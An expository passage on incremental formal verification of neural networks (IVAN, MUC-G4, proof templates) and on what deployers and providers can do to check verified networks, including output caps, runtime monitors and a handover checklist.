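*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the case splits from the original proof. IVAN records which ReLUs the verifier split, removes splits that helped little, and starts the new search from the remaining cases. For the toy network, the verifier originally split on the sign of x1 − x2. If the weight on h2 changes to 1.05, the verifier can go directly to those two cases. Their lowest margins are 0.03 and 1.1, so the property still holds. With a weight of 1.1, the first case immediately gives the counterexample at (1.45, 0.05).

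On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for digit and photograph classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu networks. Reusing old splits is safe because the tool recomputes the bounds for every case with the new weights. A poor set of old splits slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

IVAN can reuse earlier verification work only if the network's architecture is unchanged. *MUC-G4* (2025) also handles pruned networks. It keeps the smallest sets of constraints that led to a contradiction in the old proof and uses them to guide the new proof. If the old result was a counterexample, it looks for a new counterexample near the same place in the search.

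Two other methods help when the network stays the same but the queries change. One records combinations of on and off states that can't occur, and reuses them for narrower versions of the same query. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), this made the solver Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast. It would suit a provider who found a counterexample over a wide input range and then learned that the real range is narrower.

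The other method stores templates. A template is a box of values at an inner layer for which the verifier has already proved the output correct. If a later query's values at that layer fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a seven-layer network with a template after layer 3, a match saves four layers. If half the queries match, the verifier saves at most two sevenths of its work, a speed-up of 1.4 before counting the time spent making and checking templates.

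That leaves little room for gains. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that templates are very unlikely to save time in some cases. A template that covers many different queries has to leave many ReLUs undecided, and then the proof from the template fails. Their tool, which predicts when templates are worth using, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method.

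A provider who expects small changes could also prove the property for a range of weights from the start. If the weight on h2 can be anything from 0.95 to 1.05, the toy network's lowest margin is 0.03, so later rounding within that range needs no new proof. Lechner used the same idea for networks that draw their weights at random each time they run. Each uncertain weight loosens the bounds, so the method works best for small networks and small changes.

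### What a deployer can do alone

If the deployer has the weights, the provider does not have to be the one who does this work. An airline with the network file, a written rule and a free verifier can obtain the same proof as the manufacturer. Its check may be better, because the manufacturer has a reason to choose a rule that the network passes. With enough data and expertise, the airline could also fine-tune the network on the counterexamples, but it would then have to repeat the whole loop and might take over the provider's legal duties.

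A deployer who can only query the model can still test it with attacks. Khedher and colleagues recommend such tests before release because they imitate an outsider's attack. But queries alone usually can't replace a proof.

One exception is a task with a limited number of possible inputs and a table of right answers. Anyone who can run the network on every input can build a Safety Net like that of Christensen and colleagues, which stores a correction for each wrong answer. Building it doesn't require access to the weights or retraining.

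Another, more widely useful exception covers rules that are easy to enforce on the output, whatever the network does. For example, the vancomycin controller's overdose rule sets a maximum dose for each blood concentration. The pump could compute that maximum and reduce any larger dose to it. A few lines of ordinary software would then guarantee the rule for any network, without a proof about the network.

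Such a cap works because the formula gives the highest safe dose directly. No formula gives the correct label for an image classifier, so the device can't identify which outputs to change.

A safeguard can also fail by acting too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If a monitor takes over only when a stationary obstacle is 30 metres away, the car still hits it at 10 metres per second. Kresse and colleagues make the same point about blocking only commands that would be unsafe at the next step. Designing the monitor requires a model of the car, but not the network's weights.

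Deployers can do more if the provider gives them suitable verification results. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups similar inputs with the same label and uses a verifier to find how far from each group's centre the label is certain to stay the same. The device can store these centres and distances, which define the verified regions. If a new reading falls inside one of these regions, a proof supports the network's answer. Otherwise, the device can use a fallback.

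A proved limit on the network's sensitivity is even simpler to use. In the toy network, changing each input by at most ε can never change the margin by more than 2ε. A deployer who knows this needs only one query per reading. If the margin is 0.3, the label cannot change if each input changes by less than 0.15. For deeper networks, the best limit that a provider can prove is often much larger than the true one, so the label is guaranteed only against smaller disturbances.

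Randomized smoothing also works through queries, but the deployer depends on the provider to have trained the network on noisy inputs.

| What the deployer does | What it needs | Does it replace the provider's work? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a verifier | weights, architecture, rule | yes, for verification |
| Fine-tune and verify again | the same, plus data | yes |
| Sweep all inputs and store corrections | queries and a table of right answers | yes, on those inputs |
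| Cap the output | a formula for safe outputs | yes, for that rule |
| Attack through queries | queries | no |
| Use verified regions or a sensitivity limit | the provider's proofs | no, it builds on that work |
| Smooth the output | many queries per decision | partly, with a statistical guarantee |

The provider also needs information from the integrator, which builds the network into a larger product and may be the only party that knows where the sensors sit, how large their errors are and how the vehicle responds to commands. If the toy network's provider proves robustness for ε = 0.45 and the integrator then fits sensors with errors up to 0.6, the proof is still correct but no longer covers the device. The input (1, −0.1) is now possible, and the network gives the wrong answer for it. The provider should therefore get this information before writing the properties, and the integrator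 should check it again once the product is complete.

### What the provider should hand over

A statement that a network is "formally verified" gives a deployer almost nothing to check. A useful handover would contain:

- the properties in a form that a verifier can read, with the input ranges, ε, the units and any scaling applied before the network receives the inputs
- the result of every query, including counterexamples and undecided cases, with the lowest margin proved
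- the name, version and settings of each verifier, with time limits and, where possible, a proof record that another program can check
- the attacks tried, with their settings and results
- the arithmetic the proof assumes, including the number of bits, the order of additions, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once
- a hash of the exact network file
- the changes that would void the proof, and the provider's plan for verifying updates

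A hash is a short code computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single weight gives a completely different code. The deployer can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the proof. A match confirms that the file is the one named in the proof, but it doesn't cover later conversion into a program for the device. The provider should hash that program too, and explain how it checked that the program matches the original file.

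Providers may be reluctant to disclose weights, and most items on the list don't require it. But without the weights, the deployer has to trust the provider's account of the results. An outside assessor could get access to them under a confidentiality agreement, rerun the queries and confirm the hash.

The undecided cases deserve as much attention as the proofs. Suppose a provider divides a controller's input range into 10,000 boxes, and the verifier proves the required property for 9,940, finds counterexamples in 20 and runs out of time on 40. A list of the 60 unproven boxes is more useful than a summary reporting 99.4% verified, because the device can check whether a reading falls in one of them and, if so, switch to a simpler backup.
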